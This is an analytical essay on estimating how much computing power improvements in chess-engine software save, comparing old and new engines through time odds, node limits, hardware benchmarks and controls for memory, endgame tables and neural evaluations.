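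The rating list that Hippke consulted put the two engines 1,129 points apart, with Rebel at 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 13 at 3,544. He wrote that at this gap Rebel should draw one game in 2,199 and lose the rest. The standard formula gives an expected score of 0.0015, or about one draw in 330 games. One draw in 2,199 would correspond to a gap of nearly 1,460 points. Because of this mistake, Hippke estimated that collecting ten draws would take 15 days at a minute per game, when the standard formula gives a little over two.

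The 1,000 losses are also hard to reconcile with Hippke's other run, in which Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and finished about 941 points behind. At that rate, the chance of playing 1,000 games with no draws is below 1 in 10,000, so something other than luck must have differed between the runs. The losing run may have contained many copies of a few games, because Rebel's configuration turned off its opening book. Rebel may also have lost some games on time, because it communicated through an adaptor so slow that Hippke had to allow it an extra second. Either problem would invalidate the bound of 1,130.

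One way to deal with such a mismatch is to link a series of closer matches. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compares Fruit 2.2.1 with Stockfish 13 limited to a set number of nodes per move. When Fruit was too strong or too weak for a given setting, the author matched Stockfish against itself at different limits, such as 5,000 nodes against 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000, and linked the results. But each link adds sampling error. Four links with errors of 25 points each give a total error of 50 (the square root of 4 × 25²). The links in which Stockfish plays itself are also subject to self-play inflation.

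### Newer matches at long odds

More recent tests have compared engines at much larger time odds. In April 2026, Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* matched Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from before the switch to neural networks. Houdini had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, while Stockfish had 9 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10, scoring 65.5%.

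That score puts Stockfish about 111 Elo points ahead, with a standard error of 25, so the compute-saving factor is clearly above 100. If each further doubling of Houdini's time were worth 70 points, Houdini would need 1.6 more doublings to catch up, which makes the factor about 300. At 112 points per doubling the factor would be about 200, and at 54 about 420. Stockfish 18 has a trained evaluation, so the test doesn't measure search alone. The engines also had hash tables of different sizes, 256 megabytes for Houdini and 16 for Stockfish. Another forum member objected that Houdini 6 was derived from Stockfish, and Kovaci did not dispute it. If it was, the Elo gap may include some self-play inflation, even though the engines have different names.

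Kovaci's follow-up to the match shows that time odds still matter, contrary to what he concluded from the match itself. He gave Houdini the same 100:1 advantage in a tournament against 20 modern engines, and reports that it had scored 396.5 points out of 800, or 49.5%, after 40 rounds. With about 65% of the games drawn, the standard error is one percentage point, so the score is indistinguishable from even. A hundredfold increase in time was enough to bring Houdini level with the field as a whole. Although Kovaci chose the ratio in advance and the score happened to come out even, 100 is a good estimate of the factor for an average opponent in that tournament.

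The factor for any single opponent is much less certain. Kovaci also gives Houdini's running score against each engine. Against Stockfish 17, Houdini had scored 46% after 12 games, 37.5% after 20 and 33% after 30. The standard error after 12 games was about seven percentage points, so the early score was compatible with either an even match or a clear deficit. After 30 games Houdini was about 120 Elo points behind, give or take 43. It was scoring 60% against Berserk 13, another modern engine. The factor is probably well above 100 for Stockfish 17 and somewhat below 100 for Berserk.

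The largest claim, for time odds of 1,000 to 1, comes from TalkChess, a forum for people who write and test chess programs. Czub (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, asked whether today's programs could beat old ones on the 8-bit processors of around 1990. He suggested that improvements that don't fit into the memory of such machines might really be hardware progress. A member writing as syzygy replied that Stockfish had "crushed" Fruit 2.1, from 2005, on the same hardware with a thousandth of Fruit's time. Syzygy first named the winner as Stockfish 15, then corrected this to a development version from 29 April 2020, which did not yet have a neural network.

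Zhukov (2025) had posted the result in the same thread, and Zhukov's *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* gives the settings. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move. Fruit therefore had 1,050 times as much main time and 1,000 times as much increment. Both used a single core of the same processor, and the games began from set positions. In a 60-move game Fruit could use three hours, so a 100-game match could occupy a core for more than 12 days.

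If Stockfish won clearly, the compute-saving factor at this level of play is above 1,000. Syzygy's account doesn't include the score or the number of games, so readers can't judge how firm that bound is. The indirect route gives another reason for some caution, because Rebel13.nl lists Stockfish 11 at about 3,500 and Fruit at about 2,700, and an 800-point gap at 112 points per doubling gives a factor of only about 140. But the 112-point figure comes from self-play at no more than 16 seconds per move, and Fruit may gain much less from extra time when it already has three minutes. At 70 points per doubling, the same gap would give a factor of about 2,800, so the claim is plausible. Finding the factor itself would require cutting Stockfish's time until the two engines were evenly matched.

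## Putting old and new hardware on one scale

Time odds on one machine give a ratio between two engines, but they don't show which historical computer the slower side represents. Few experimenters want to play thousands of games on a 1995 Pentium, so they imitate it by restricting a modern computer. To compare engines on their native hardware this way, they have to work out which old processor a given limit on the new machine corresponds to.

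### Limiting nodes or time

Stockfish searches about 6,200 nodes per second on a 75 MHz Pentium, or about 139,500 nodes in 22.5 seconds. A modern machine running Stockfish at 7.8 million nodes per second searches the same number in 0.018 seconds. To match the Pentium's search on the modern machine, the experimenter can limit the engine to either 139,500 nodes or 0.018 seconds per move.

Node limits are safer at such short times, because an engine checks the clock only now and then. In the forum thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz?*, MikeB (2016) divided Stockfish's thinking time to imitate a 33 MHz 486, the Intel processor before the Pentium. The settings work out at about 833 nodes per second. With 1/2,400 of its normal time, Stockfish scored 27.5 out of 40 against an engine rated 2,604, which gives a performance rating of 2,722, plus or minus 90. But MikeB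 also printed games at 1/12,000 of normal time, and they record 0.1 or 0.2 seconds for almost every Stockfish move, although its allotted time was about 0.0002 seconds. Some of the extra time may be communication between programs, but the engine may also have searched much more than a real 486 could.

Slowing down a physical machine to imitate an older one can also mislead. In the thread with MikeB's test, hammerklavier switched off the cache (the small, fast memory close to the processor) of a Pentium II, measured 6,000 nodes per second, and took this to be similar to a 486 at 66 MHz. In 2017, hammerklavier's *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* reported that a real 486-class chip running Stockfish 6 examined only 1,400 to 2,000 nodes per second, even at 133 MHz. The earlier estimate was therefore at least three times too high.

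### From nodes to MIPS to years

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran about 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, some against older engines to calibrate the ratings. He varied the number of nodes per game and kept memory constant. He then used old benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines to convert his results into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and used the release dates of processors to match MIPS to calendar years.

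Stockfish 8 had a rating of roughly 3,400 at about 100,000 MIPS. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, when it had about 1,500 times less compute. That was 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

Hippke put the error in compute at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%, with up to two years of error in the dates. This seems optimistic, because instructions differ in how much work they do and MIPS doesn't account for the time a processor spends waiting for memory. The post's numbers are also hard to reconcile with his later ones. In the post, Stockfish 8 drops below 3,000 Elo at a few thousand MIPS, so losing the next 150 points would take a further cut in compute of around fortyfold. In his 2021 measurements, a 2.2-fold cut is enough to lower the rating from 3,000 to 2,850.

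### A ladder of halvings

For the second version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced MIPS with measured Stockfish speeds. He began with a published rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64 with 15 minutes for 40 moves. A benchmark gave 721,000 nodes per second for a 2.2 GHz version of this processor, which he scaled up to 777,000. (Scaling by clock speed gives 787,000, a trivial difference.) Fifteen minutes for 40 moves is 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search about 17.5 million nodes at 777,000 nodes per second.

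On a computer running Stockfish ten times as fast, the same number of nodes takes 2.24 seconds, or 90 seconds for 40 moves. Hippke played Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds against a copy with 45, subtracted the Elo difference from 3,302, and continued downwards by halvings:

| Thousand nodes per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3,302 | |
| 8,738 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3,268 | 20 |
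| 2,185 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1,903 | 335 |

The losses vary erratically, even though Hippke raised the number of games from 100 to 1,000 for the lower half. With 1,000 games, the standard error should be below 20 points, so chance can't explain a loss of 175 followed by one of 86. Timing might explain it, because the command he prints limits time, and 4,300 nodes would take his example machine about half a millisecond.

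The lower ratings are probably also too low. Every step is a match between two copies of Stockfish 8, so self-play inflation adds up down the ladder. Against an unrelated engine, MikeB's slowed Stockfish, with a nominal 2,000 nodes per move, performed about 800 points above the ladder's bottom row. An overrunning clock may explain much of that gap, but relying on the bottom few rows would be unwise.

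### Which year the level belongs to

Hippke then looked up how many nodes per second Stockfish reached on processors within his 1,000-dollar limit:

| Processor | Year | Thousand nodes per second | Speed advantage of the 5950X |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485 | 1 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127 | 563 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6.2 | 11,530 |
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1 | 71,485 |

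The gain since the 75 MHz Pentium is 13.5 doublings in 26 years, or one every 1.9 years. Clock speed would be a poor substitute for these measurements, because the Pentium III has 6.7 times the clock speed of the older Pentium but runs Stockfish 20 times as fast.

Hippke presents all of these as speeds of Stockfish 8, but the two oldest match hammerklavier's measurements of Stockfish 6, the only version that would run. Hippke allows an error of "a factor of a few" for machines from before 2000.

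A larger problem is the thinking time. Interpolating in the ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches 2,850 at about 83,000 nodes per move. The processor this requires depends on how long a move may take:

| Seconds per move | Nodes per second needed | Nearest processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,000 | between the 75 MHz Pentium and the Pentium III |
| 22.5 | 3,700 | between a fast 486 and the 75 MHz Pentium |
| 180 | 460 | slower than the 386DX |

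Hippke's date of 1997 for Kasparov's level doesn't follow from his baseline of 22.5 seconds per move. He put typical speeds at about 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2021. Extending that growth rate back to 1997 gives a little over 80,000 nodes per second, so the date fits only if the engine has about one second per move. He may have read nodes per move as nodes per second when he assigned dates to the curve.

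At 22.5 seconds, the answer is 1995 or slightly earlier, close to the 1994 of his first version. A rough estimate by the forum member Vincent Lejeune, in hammerklavier's thread, is also consistent with the earlier date. He expected the later Stockfish 11 to play at 2,900 to 2,950 on a 75 MHz Pentium, and Hippke's ladder puts Stockfish 8 at about 2,980 on that machine. At three minutes per move, a normal pace for serious human games, even a 386 would be fast enough in theory. All of these dates assume that a rating of 2,850 on a list of engines means the same strength as Kasparov's 2,850 against humans, which is uncertain.

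### Why one hardware ratio does not fit every engine

Stockfish's speedup between two processors may not apply to another program, because programs differ in how much computation they use per node. Steve Maughan, writing in the same thread as MikeB, recalled that two engines he owned in 1991 each searched about 1,000 nodes per second on a 16 MHz 386SX. Stockfish 6 needed a 33 MHz 386DX to reach that speed, so it uses at least twice as many clock cycles per node. The factor of 800 that Hippke found between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 is a ratio of nodes, so it also needs correcting for computation per node. If Rebel examined four nodes in the time Stockfish took for one, the saving in compute would be a factor of 200.

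Several cores also search less effectively than one core with the same total speed. Cores that search one tree together repeat some of each other's work and explore branches that a single core would already have pruned. *sf pb benchmarks*, a table of how long different computers take to solve a set of chess positions with Stockfish, gives an idea of the loss. In it, a processor with 64 threads (streams of instructions that run side by side) examined 99.8 million nodes per second and took 115 seconds, while one with 32 threads examined 93.2 million per second and took 77 seconds. The 64-thread machine therefore examined 1.6 times as many nodes to reach the same solutions. The set has only five positions, and parallel search is partly random, so the exact ratio means little.

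Hippke noted in the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that almost all engines from before about 1996 could not use several cores or used them badly. The 5950X has 16 cores, so its 11,530-fold advantage over the old Pentium doesn't apply to an engine that uses only one. This supports Christiano's suggestion to use a single processor for the run on old hardware.

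Modern processors also have vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. A neural network is largely this kind of repeated arithmetic, so a version of Stockfish with a network would slow down far more on a 1995 Pentium than the older versions in Hippke's table do. Software noticeably affects speed even on recent chips. Lejeune, in *AMD Ryzen 9 7950X*, lists speeds from 51.8 to 61.2 million nodes per second for the same processor and the same Stockfish 14.1, depending on which instructions the program was built to use. Another member reports 93 million with asmFish, a rewrite of an older Stockfish in assembly language.

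Such changes can alter the ranking of two machines. *AMD 9950x with Stockfish* (Hai, 2024) reports that an AMD processor was about 1.8 times as fast as an Apple one with Stockfish 14.1. With the newest development version, the Apple processor was slightly ahead, because the developers had improved the program for it. A benchmark result therefore depends on the program and its build as well as the processor.

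Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies on a large neural network and normally runs on a graphics chip, is an extreme case. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that it would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 would need about half as much compute to match it. Leela's strength fell faster than Stockfish's as he reduced the compute, especially without a graphics chip. The true gap may well be larger than a factor of two. If Hippke got that figure by slowing down a modern processor, his simulation kept the vector instructions that a real Pentium of that speed lacked. A large network might not run on the old machine at all.

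Deep Blue has no simple equivalent in any of these units. Its 30 general processors ran at 120 MHz each, so their combined clock speed was only 12 times that of a 300 MHz Pentium II. Measuring in MIPS would leave out nearly all the work of its 480 chess chips, which used circuits instead of a general program. Counting nodes would include that work, but would treat a node evaluated by a fixed circuit as equal to one given Stockfish's more elaborate evaluation.

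Deep Blue's level of play is not well known either. AI Impacts notes that beating Kasparov in one match does not show that Deep Blue's rating was higher than his, and Hippke admits that his rating of 2,900 for the machine is somewhat arbitrary. It is better to leave Deep Blue out of the conversion and use ordinary processors.

### Price as a unit

Comparing what the same money buys avoids having to define an operation. For his match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, hippke again looked for good processors below 1,000 dollars. He chose an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 and the 5950X for 2021. Their speeds were 10 and 78 million nodes per second, a hardware gain of about 8 times.

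This is the relevant number for what a chess player could buy in each year. But two processors under a price ceiling may differ in price, and part of the gain comes from additional cores. The speed of the 5950X is also fairly uncertain. Hippke had used 71 million a day earlier, and *sf pb benchmarks* lists 39 million with 16 threads and a different version of Stockfish.

### Measuring both engines on both machines

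Christiano's remedy, in the comments under his post, was to measure the speed of the old and the new engine on both the old and the new hardware. This gives four numbers. He also wanted each engine's rating as a function of nodes per move. If the engines play equally well when the old one examines $N_{\text{old}}$ nodes and the new one $N_{\text{new}}$, and their speeds on a given machine are $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$, then on that machine

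$$\text{compute-saving factor} = \frac{N_{\text{old}}/v_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}/v_{\text{new}}} = \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new engine needs a hundredth as many nodes as the old one to play equally well. On the old machine, the old engine examines 20,000 nodes per second and the new one 5,000. On one core of the new machine, they examine 4 million and 2 million. The compute-saving factor is then 100 × 5,000 / 20,000 = 25 on the old machine and 100 × 2 / 4 = 50 on the new one, even though the games are the same. The new hardware makes the old engine 200 times faster and the new engine 400 times faster. An experimenter who measured only Stockfish, the new engine, would use 400 for both.

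Christiano was willing to replace nodes with any other measure proportional to the computing resources a search uses. He hoped that using only consumer processors in the experiment would leave an uncertainty of about a factor of two.

Hippke replied that nobody needs to start up an old computer for this, since plenty of trustworthy old benchmarks exist. That is true for many processors, but the benchmarks rarely cover both engines. Testers often have to link them in a chain, with one program measured on machines A and B and another on B and C. In *Processor benchmarks*, Đošić asked how three processors from around 2000 compare. Carl Bicknell had records going back to the 286, the processor before the 386, and expressed them all as the speed a single engine, Rybka 4.1, would have if it could run on each chip.

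Every link in such a chain adds error. If each of five links is off by a factor of 1.3 in a random direction, the total will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. If all five err in the same direction, it will be off by 3.7, which is more than the factor of two Christiano hoped for. Running both engines on one surviving machine from the period would make the chain unnecessary, and hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on a Pentium, so this is possible for at least that engine.

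## Controlling for memory, endgame tables, opening books and trained evaluation

Converting between processors only equalises calculation speed. A modern engine also has more memory than a 1990s engine, larger endgame tables and opening books, and usually an evaluation trained on powerful machines. If only one side has these resources, the compute-saving factor includes their effect as if it were better software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano asked experimenters to match the old machine's memory. He preferred that they exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old engine's team could have obtained. If they could not exclude it, he wanted them to at least measure its influence.

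### Hash tables

A chess engine finds positions in its hash table by a numerical key. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the usual method, in which the engine has a fixed random 64-bit number for each kind of piece on each square and combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board into one key. The key determines where in the table the engine stores the position's value and the depth of the search that produced it. When the engine meets the position again, it uses the stored value only if that search was deep enough. In a small table, many positions map to the same place, so the engine has to overwrite some of them and repeat the search if it meets one of those again.

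It isn't clear how much memory Stockfish had in Hippke's experiments. He said his 2020 runs used Stockfish 8's default, which he gave as 1 GB. A year later he gave the default as 128 MB, but Stockfish's current documentation lists 16 MB. One of his printed commands sets 128 MB explicitly. Wherever he relied on the default, the engine may have had much less memory than he thought. Even 128 MB was a lot for the period. Hippke calls it possible but uncommon on a 486, and home PCs in 1995 usually had 8 or 16 MB in total.

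Hippke thought that the size of the hash table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few Elo points. Christiano was less sure, and expected memory to affect strength somewhat independently of the number of nodes searched. He wanted ratings for both engines with the old machine's memory and with the new machine's. He was unsure how memory should scale with compute, but suggested keeping their ratio fixed.

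Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' measurements, has figures for version 15.1. They give the change in Elo relative to a large table, for games with one minute and four minutes per side plus a small increment per move:

| Hash table | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 240 s + 2.4 s per move |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | 0 | −1 |
| 16 MB | +1 | −21 |
| 8 MB | −11 | −32 |
| 4 MB | −22 | −52 |
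| 2 MB | −30 | −67 |
| 1 MB | −48 | −95 |

The errors are roughly 9 to 13 points in the shorter games and 4 to 7 in the longer ones. At a million nodes per second, an engine in the one-minute games examines about 1.5 million nodes per move. A 75 MHz Pentium running Stockfish would examine 1.1 million in three minutes, so the one-minute column is a fair guide to how much a small table would have weakened an engine in a tournament game in 1995. Hippke's estimate of a "few ELO" is about right for 16 MB, but too low for the 4 MB or so that a home PC could have spared.

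The developers' advice also suggests an answer to Christiano's question about scaling. They recommend 16 MB for ten-second games, 64 MB for one-minute games and 192 MB for three-minute games, multiplied by the number of threads. These sizes grow roughly in proportion to the nodes searched, which keeps the table less than about 30% full. Memory beyond that makes little difference. fastgm's *Hash experiment* compared table sizes from 128 to 2,048 MB for the engine Komodo Dragon, at two minutes per game plus a second per move, and found the choice relatively unimportant.

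According to a forum member in *I tested berserk 2M hash against 256M hash*, the search slows down only when the table's size falls below a tenth of the number of nodes searched. Below that point, under the best overwriting scheme the member tried, speed grows as the twelfth root of the table's size, so a table 4,096 times larger doubles the speed. Stockfish appears to be more sensitive to table size. By this rule, cutting its table from 64 MB to 1 MB in the four-minute games should slow it by a factor of $64^{1/12}$, or 1.4, which is a loss of about 35 Elo points at 70 points per doubling of speed, but the measured loss was 94 points.

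The rule still gives a rough estimate of how much limited memory would slow Rebel 6 in the second match. To equal Stockfish 13, Rebel might need 11,000 times its 16 million nodes per move, or 176 billion. Its largest hash table is 512 MB, which would hold about 50 million positions at 10 bytes each. A tenth of the nodes is some 350 times that number, and $350^{1/12}$ is 1.6. Rebel would need at least 1.6 times as long as an estimate that ignores memory suggests, and probably longer if it is as sensitive as Stockfish.

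Unequal memory can also mislead experienced testers. *size of hash tables engines need at bullet time control?* reproduces a note from May 2024 in which Stockfish's developers withdrew a change. It had appeared to gain 12 Elo points, plus or minus 3.7, in two tests with very long games, but the old version had been running with 64 MB of hash instead of 512 MB.

### Endgame tables

Hippke wrote that seven-piece endgame tables take up 140 TB and seem to be worth about 50 Elo points. That size is correct for the Lomonosov tables, which come from a team in Moscow. Regan also gives 140 TB for them, although Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gives 100 TB. The Lomonosov tables record how many moves remain until checkmate. Engines normally use the more compact Syzygy tables, which cover the same 424 trillion positions in 18.4 TB. The part of the Syzygy tables that records only whether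 a position is won, drawn or lost takes up about 8.5 TB.

The 50 points look much too high for Stockfish. Uski's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* reports a test of 38,184 one-minute games with that 8.5 TB part held entirely in memory. The tables gained 1.8 points, plus or minus 1.5. Another forum member replied that the tables covered only six pieces. Uski denied this, and the size supports Uski, since the complete six-piece set takes only about 150 GB. An earlier test, in Uski's *7 piece tablebase "benefit"* (2021), compared Stockfish with no tables and with five-, six- and seven-piece tables. After 1,500 games each, all four versions were within 4 points of one another.

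Endgame tables helped earlier versions of Stockfish more. In the Stockfish project's tests with ten-second games, six-piece tables added 14 to 17 points for every version from 6 to 11. The gain fell to 7 points in version 12, which introduced the neural network, and to under 3 in version 15. Version 17.1 gained 1.3 points, plus or minus 1.5, in a test quoted in Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*. The network probably evaluates simple endings well enough that the engine rarely needs to look them up. An engine from the 1990s might gain more than Stockfish 6 did, but nobody seems to have measured this.

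The tables available in 1995 were also much smaller. *The Effect of Endgame Tablebases on Modern Chess Engines* (Peterson, 2018) gives 7.1 GB for the five-piece tables in an older format, which is more than most home PCs could store in 1995. Generating the six-piece Syzygy tables takes an estimated 16 GB of working memory, and the seven-piece tables take roughly 1 TB. No chess team in 1995 could have afforded that much memory, so Christiano's rule excludes both. The simplest solution is to turn off endgame tables for both engines, which weakens the old one only slightly. In a test with a development version of Stockfish 10, four-piece tables made no difference and five-piece tables added about 9 points.

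The program that runs the match can still use endgame tables to stop a game once the result is certain, as fastgm did. This saves time and gives neither engine any information.

### Opening books and starting positions

Opening books grew along with storage. Czub points out that a program on tape could not have used the large books that later fit on floppy disks and hard drives. Hippke thinks books have little influence and suspects that it has shrunk as engines improved, but he gives no measurement. A book can decide a single game, as Deep Blue's loss to Fritz in 1995 showed, but it matters much less over hundreds of games from set positions, because the opening moves have already been made.

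The choice of starting positions affects the Elo difference, though. Stockfish's developers often test on positions that favour one side, because these produce fewer draws. In ten-second games, version 17 led version 14 by 165 points from such positions and by 108 from a more balanced set. In one-minute games, it led by 164 points from the positions that favour one side and by 72 from the more balanced set.

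The compute-saving factor is much less sensitive to this choice. The developers also gave version 14 four, six and eight times as much time. Interpolating between their ten-second results gives equal strength when version 14 has 6.5 times as much time from the unbalanced positions and 5.3 times as much from the balanced ones. This is another reason to equalise the engines by adjusting their time instead of converting an Elo difference, which depends more on the positions used.

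### Thinking on the opponent's time

An engine can keep searching during its opponent's turn, which chess programmers call pondering. It predicts the opponent's next move and searches the position that follows. If the prediction is right, the engine has a head start on its own move. Otherwise, the work is mostly wasted. Hippke estimates that an engine can use about 50% more time this way and that 60% of its predictions are right, so pondering is similar to 30% more time. At 70 Elo points per doubling, this would be worth about 26 points.

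Christiano's limit of a factor of two assumes that both engines have similar thinking times. At long time odds, the gain from pondering can be much larger. If the old engine has 100 times as long as the new one, the new one could ponder for 100 times its own allowance while the old one thinks. If 60% of its guesses were right, it would average 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 61 times as much useful thinking time as the experimenter intended. Pondering therefore has to be off for both engines.

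### Trained evaluations

Knowledge that developers produced with large computers is harder to equalise. The main example is NNUE, a type of efficiently updatable neural network that Stockfish has used since version 12. A chess move affects only one or two pieces, so the engine adjusts the network's first calculations instead of redoing them for every node. When the developers turned off this shortcut, Stockfish examined 46% fewer nodes per second and lost 68 Elo points in one-minute games.

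The Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 12 ahead of Stockfish 11 by 168 points at short time controls, 105 at long ones and 90 at very long ones. The versions are almost eight months apart, so the gap includes improvements other than the switch to a network for evaluation. A cleaner test would compare the last build with the handwritten evaluation, from 30 July 2020, to the first with a network, from 2 August. Stockfish's developers list both builds in their records of the engine's speed.

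The node count in such a match does not include the training. Kominek, in the same forum thread as Czub, described the Stockfish developers' equipment as "effectively a supercomputer cluster". He wrote that today's Stockfish runs on phones but could not exist if its developers had only phones to work with. By this argument, a modern Stockfish slowed down to the speed of a 1995 PC still benefits from the modern hardware used to develop it.

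Christiano excluded such knowledge because he wanted to forecast what more research effort would achieve. If a network improves mainly because its developers can afford more training, its gains overstate the returns to human research. But a player who installs the new engine still gets stronger play from the same machine, and every copy benefits from training that the developers paid for once. Kominek also sees merit in this view. He thinks that running new engines on old machines reveals dramatic improvements in software, however they came about, and that nobody can fully separate what hardware and software contributed to each other.

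Which argument applies depends on the purpose of the measurement. The network is progress for someone measuring how much running compute a given level of play requires, but someone estimating the returns to research has to allow for the training compute before counting it as progress. An experimenter can serve both purposes by running the match once with the last version before the network and once with a current version, and publishing both factors.

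Even the first of these runs doesn't exclude all the compute that developers spent. Regan notes that programmers had come to set the weights in handwritten evaluations by massive testing. Stockfish's developers say that it takes tens of thousands of games to measure small improvements accurately. At half a minute per game, 50,000 games take about 17 days on one modern processor core. If that core examines a million nodes per second, a 75 MHz Pentium would need about eight years to search the same number. Stockfish 8 has no neural network, but its developers could test far more ideas than a team in 1995. Christiano's rule, applied strictly, would also exclude part of the resulting progress, but there is no obvious way to do that.

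### When a few Elo points matter

Hippke and others call several of these effects small because they amount to few Elo points, but the effect on the compute-saving factor also depends on how much an engine gains from more compute. As with a rating gap between two engines, a resource worth $E$ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by $2^{E/g}$, where $g$ is the gain per doubling. At 70 points per doubling, Hippke's 50 points for endgame tables would equal $2^{50/70}$, or 1.6 times the compute. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points in the first halving of Hippke's ladder, near 17 million nodes per move. At that rate, 50 points would equal $2^{50/14}$, or about 12 times the compute.

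The measured effects give less extreme results:

| Resource | Elo | Compute at 70 per doubling | Compute at 14 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece tables, recent Stockfish | 1.8 | 1.02 times | 1.09 times |
| Six-piece tables, Stockfish 8 | 15.8 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 256 MB of hash instead of 16, four-minute games | 21.4 | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |

Both numbers in the exponent should come from similar games, but in the last column they don't. Stockfish 8's gain of 15.8 points comes from ten-second games, where a doubling is worth far more than 14 points. The developers estimate that a 1% increase in speed is worth 2.1 Elo points in ten-second games and 1.4 in one-minute games. In their tests of a development version of Stockfish 10, six-piece tables gained about 20 points in ten-second games, equivalent to a 10% increase in speed, and 10.6 points in one-minute games, equivalent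 to 7%. Playing longer games nearly halved the gain in Elo but had little effect on its equivalent in compute.

Matches between versions 14 and 17 of Stockfish show the opposite pattern. From the unbalanced positions, version 17 was ahead by about 165 points in both ten-second and one-minute games. The developers estimate that version 14 needs about 6 times as much time as version 17 to draw level in the shorter games, and 16 times as much in the longer ones. They must have extrapolated the 16, because the largest ratio they tested was 8, and version 17 still led by 46 points. The same Elo lead therefore means a much larger compute-saving factor when both engines have more time.

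A large effect in Elo can correspond to a modest effect in compute. In five-second games from unbalanced positions, version 12 was 174 points ahead of version 11, while 20% more time improved version 11 by about 40 points. Closing the gap would take a little over four such increases, or about $1.2^{4.3} \approx 2.2$ times as much time. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because each further increase in time helps less.

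### Settings for a fair match

For a match between an engine from the mid-1990s and a modern one, the following settings apply Christiano's rule as far as is practical:

| Resource | On the old machine | On the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table | The same size for both engines, within what the old machine could spare (about 4 MB on a home PC) | Enough to keep each engine's table under 30% full, or the old engine's maximum if that is smaller |
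| Endgame tables | Off for both engines; the match program may use them to end decided games | The same |
| Opening books | Off; play each starting position twice, with colours reversed | The same |
| Pondering | Off | Off |
| Evaluation | Last Stockfish version without a neural network | Current version, plus a second run with the last version without a network |

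## Mistakes in reading graphs of strength against compute

The compute-saving factor is the older engine's compute divided by the newer engine's compute at the reference level. On a graph, these two compute values are found where a horizontal line at that level crosses the engines' scaling curves.

*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* plots rating against nodes per move for two versions of Stockfish 13, one with its neural network and one with the handwritten evaluation. At very high node counts, the version with the network needs only a sixteenth as many nodes to reach the same rating. The vertical distance between the curves is about 100 Elo points at 64 million nodes per move. Below 700 or 800 nodes, the network gives no advantage. The handwritten evaluation is about twice as fast, so the 16-fold saving in nodes is only about an 8-fold saving in computing time.

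The horizontal distance between two curves doesn't depend on how Elo spaces out levels of play. If you replaced Elo with any other measure that rises with strength, the curves would change shape, but two equally strong engines would still be at the same height. In a test in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, the engine Komodo 9.3 gained fewer Elo points from each successive doubling of its time. Dann Corbit objected that an hour of thought clearly produces a better move than a second does, and that the ratings don't show this because careful play by both sides leads to more draws. If he is right, the vertical gaps understate the improvement at long time controls, but the horizontal distances are still correct.

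### A drop along one curve

It is easy to mistake a fall along one engine's curve for a gap between two engines. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 drops to Kasparov's level of 2,850 Elo when its compute is cut 1,500-fold, from about 100,000 to 68 MIPS. That cut can't all be credited to better software, because the program is the same at both ends and loses 550 Elo points between them. Measuring how much compute better software saves requires a second curve, showing how much an older engine needs to reach 2,850.

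The same graph also shows the ratings of each year's top engines. Each point is a different program on a different machine, so the points don't form a second scaling curve, though they look like one. The slope of the yearly line combines better programs with faster machines, so it doesn't show how much any one engine gains from extra compute. One can still compare Stockfish 8 with a single point. In Hippke's 2021 version, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, and contemporary PC engines reach it in about 2006. The nine-year gap therefore compares Stockfish 8 with the engines of 2006.

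### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

Hippke's 2020 post notes that the plot is linear in time and logarithmic in compute, and concludes that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute. That doesn't follow. Suppose ratings rise by $b$ points a year and compute doubles every $T$ years from a starting value $C_0$. After $t$ years,

$$E = E_0 + bt \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = C_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

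Solving the second equation for $t$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$E = E_0 + bT \log_2\frac{C}{C_0}$$

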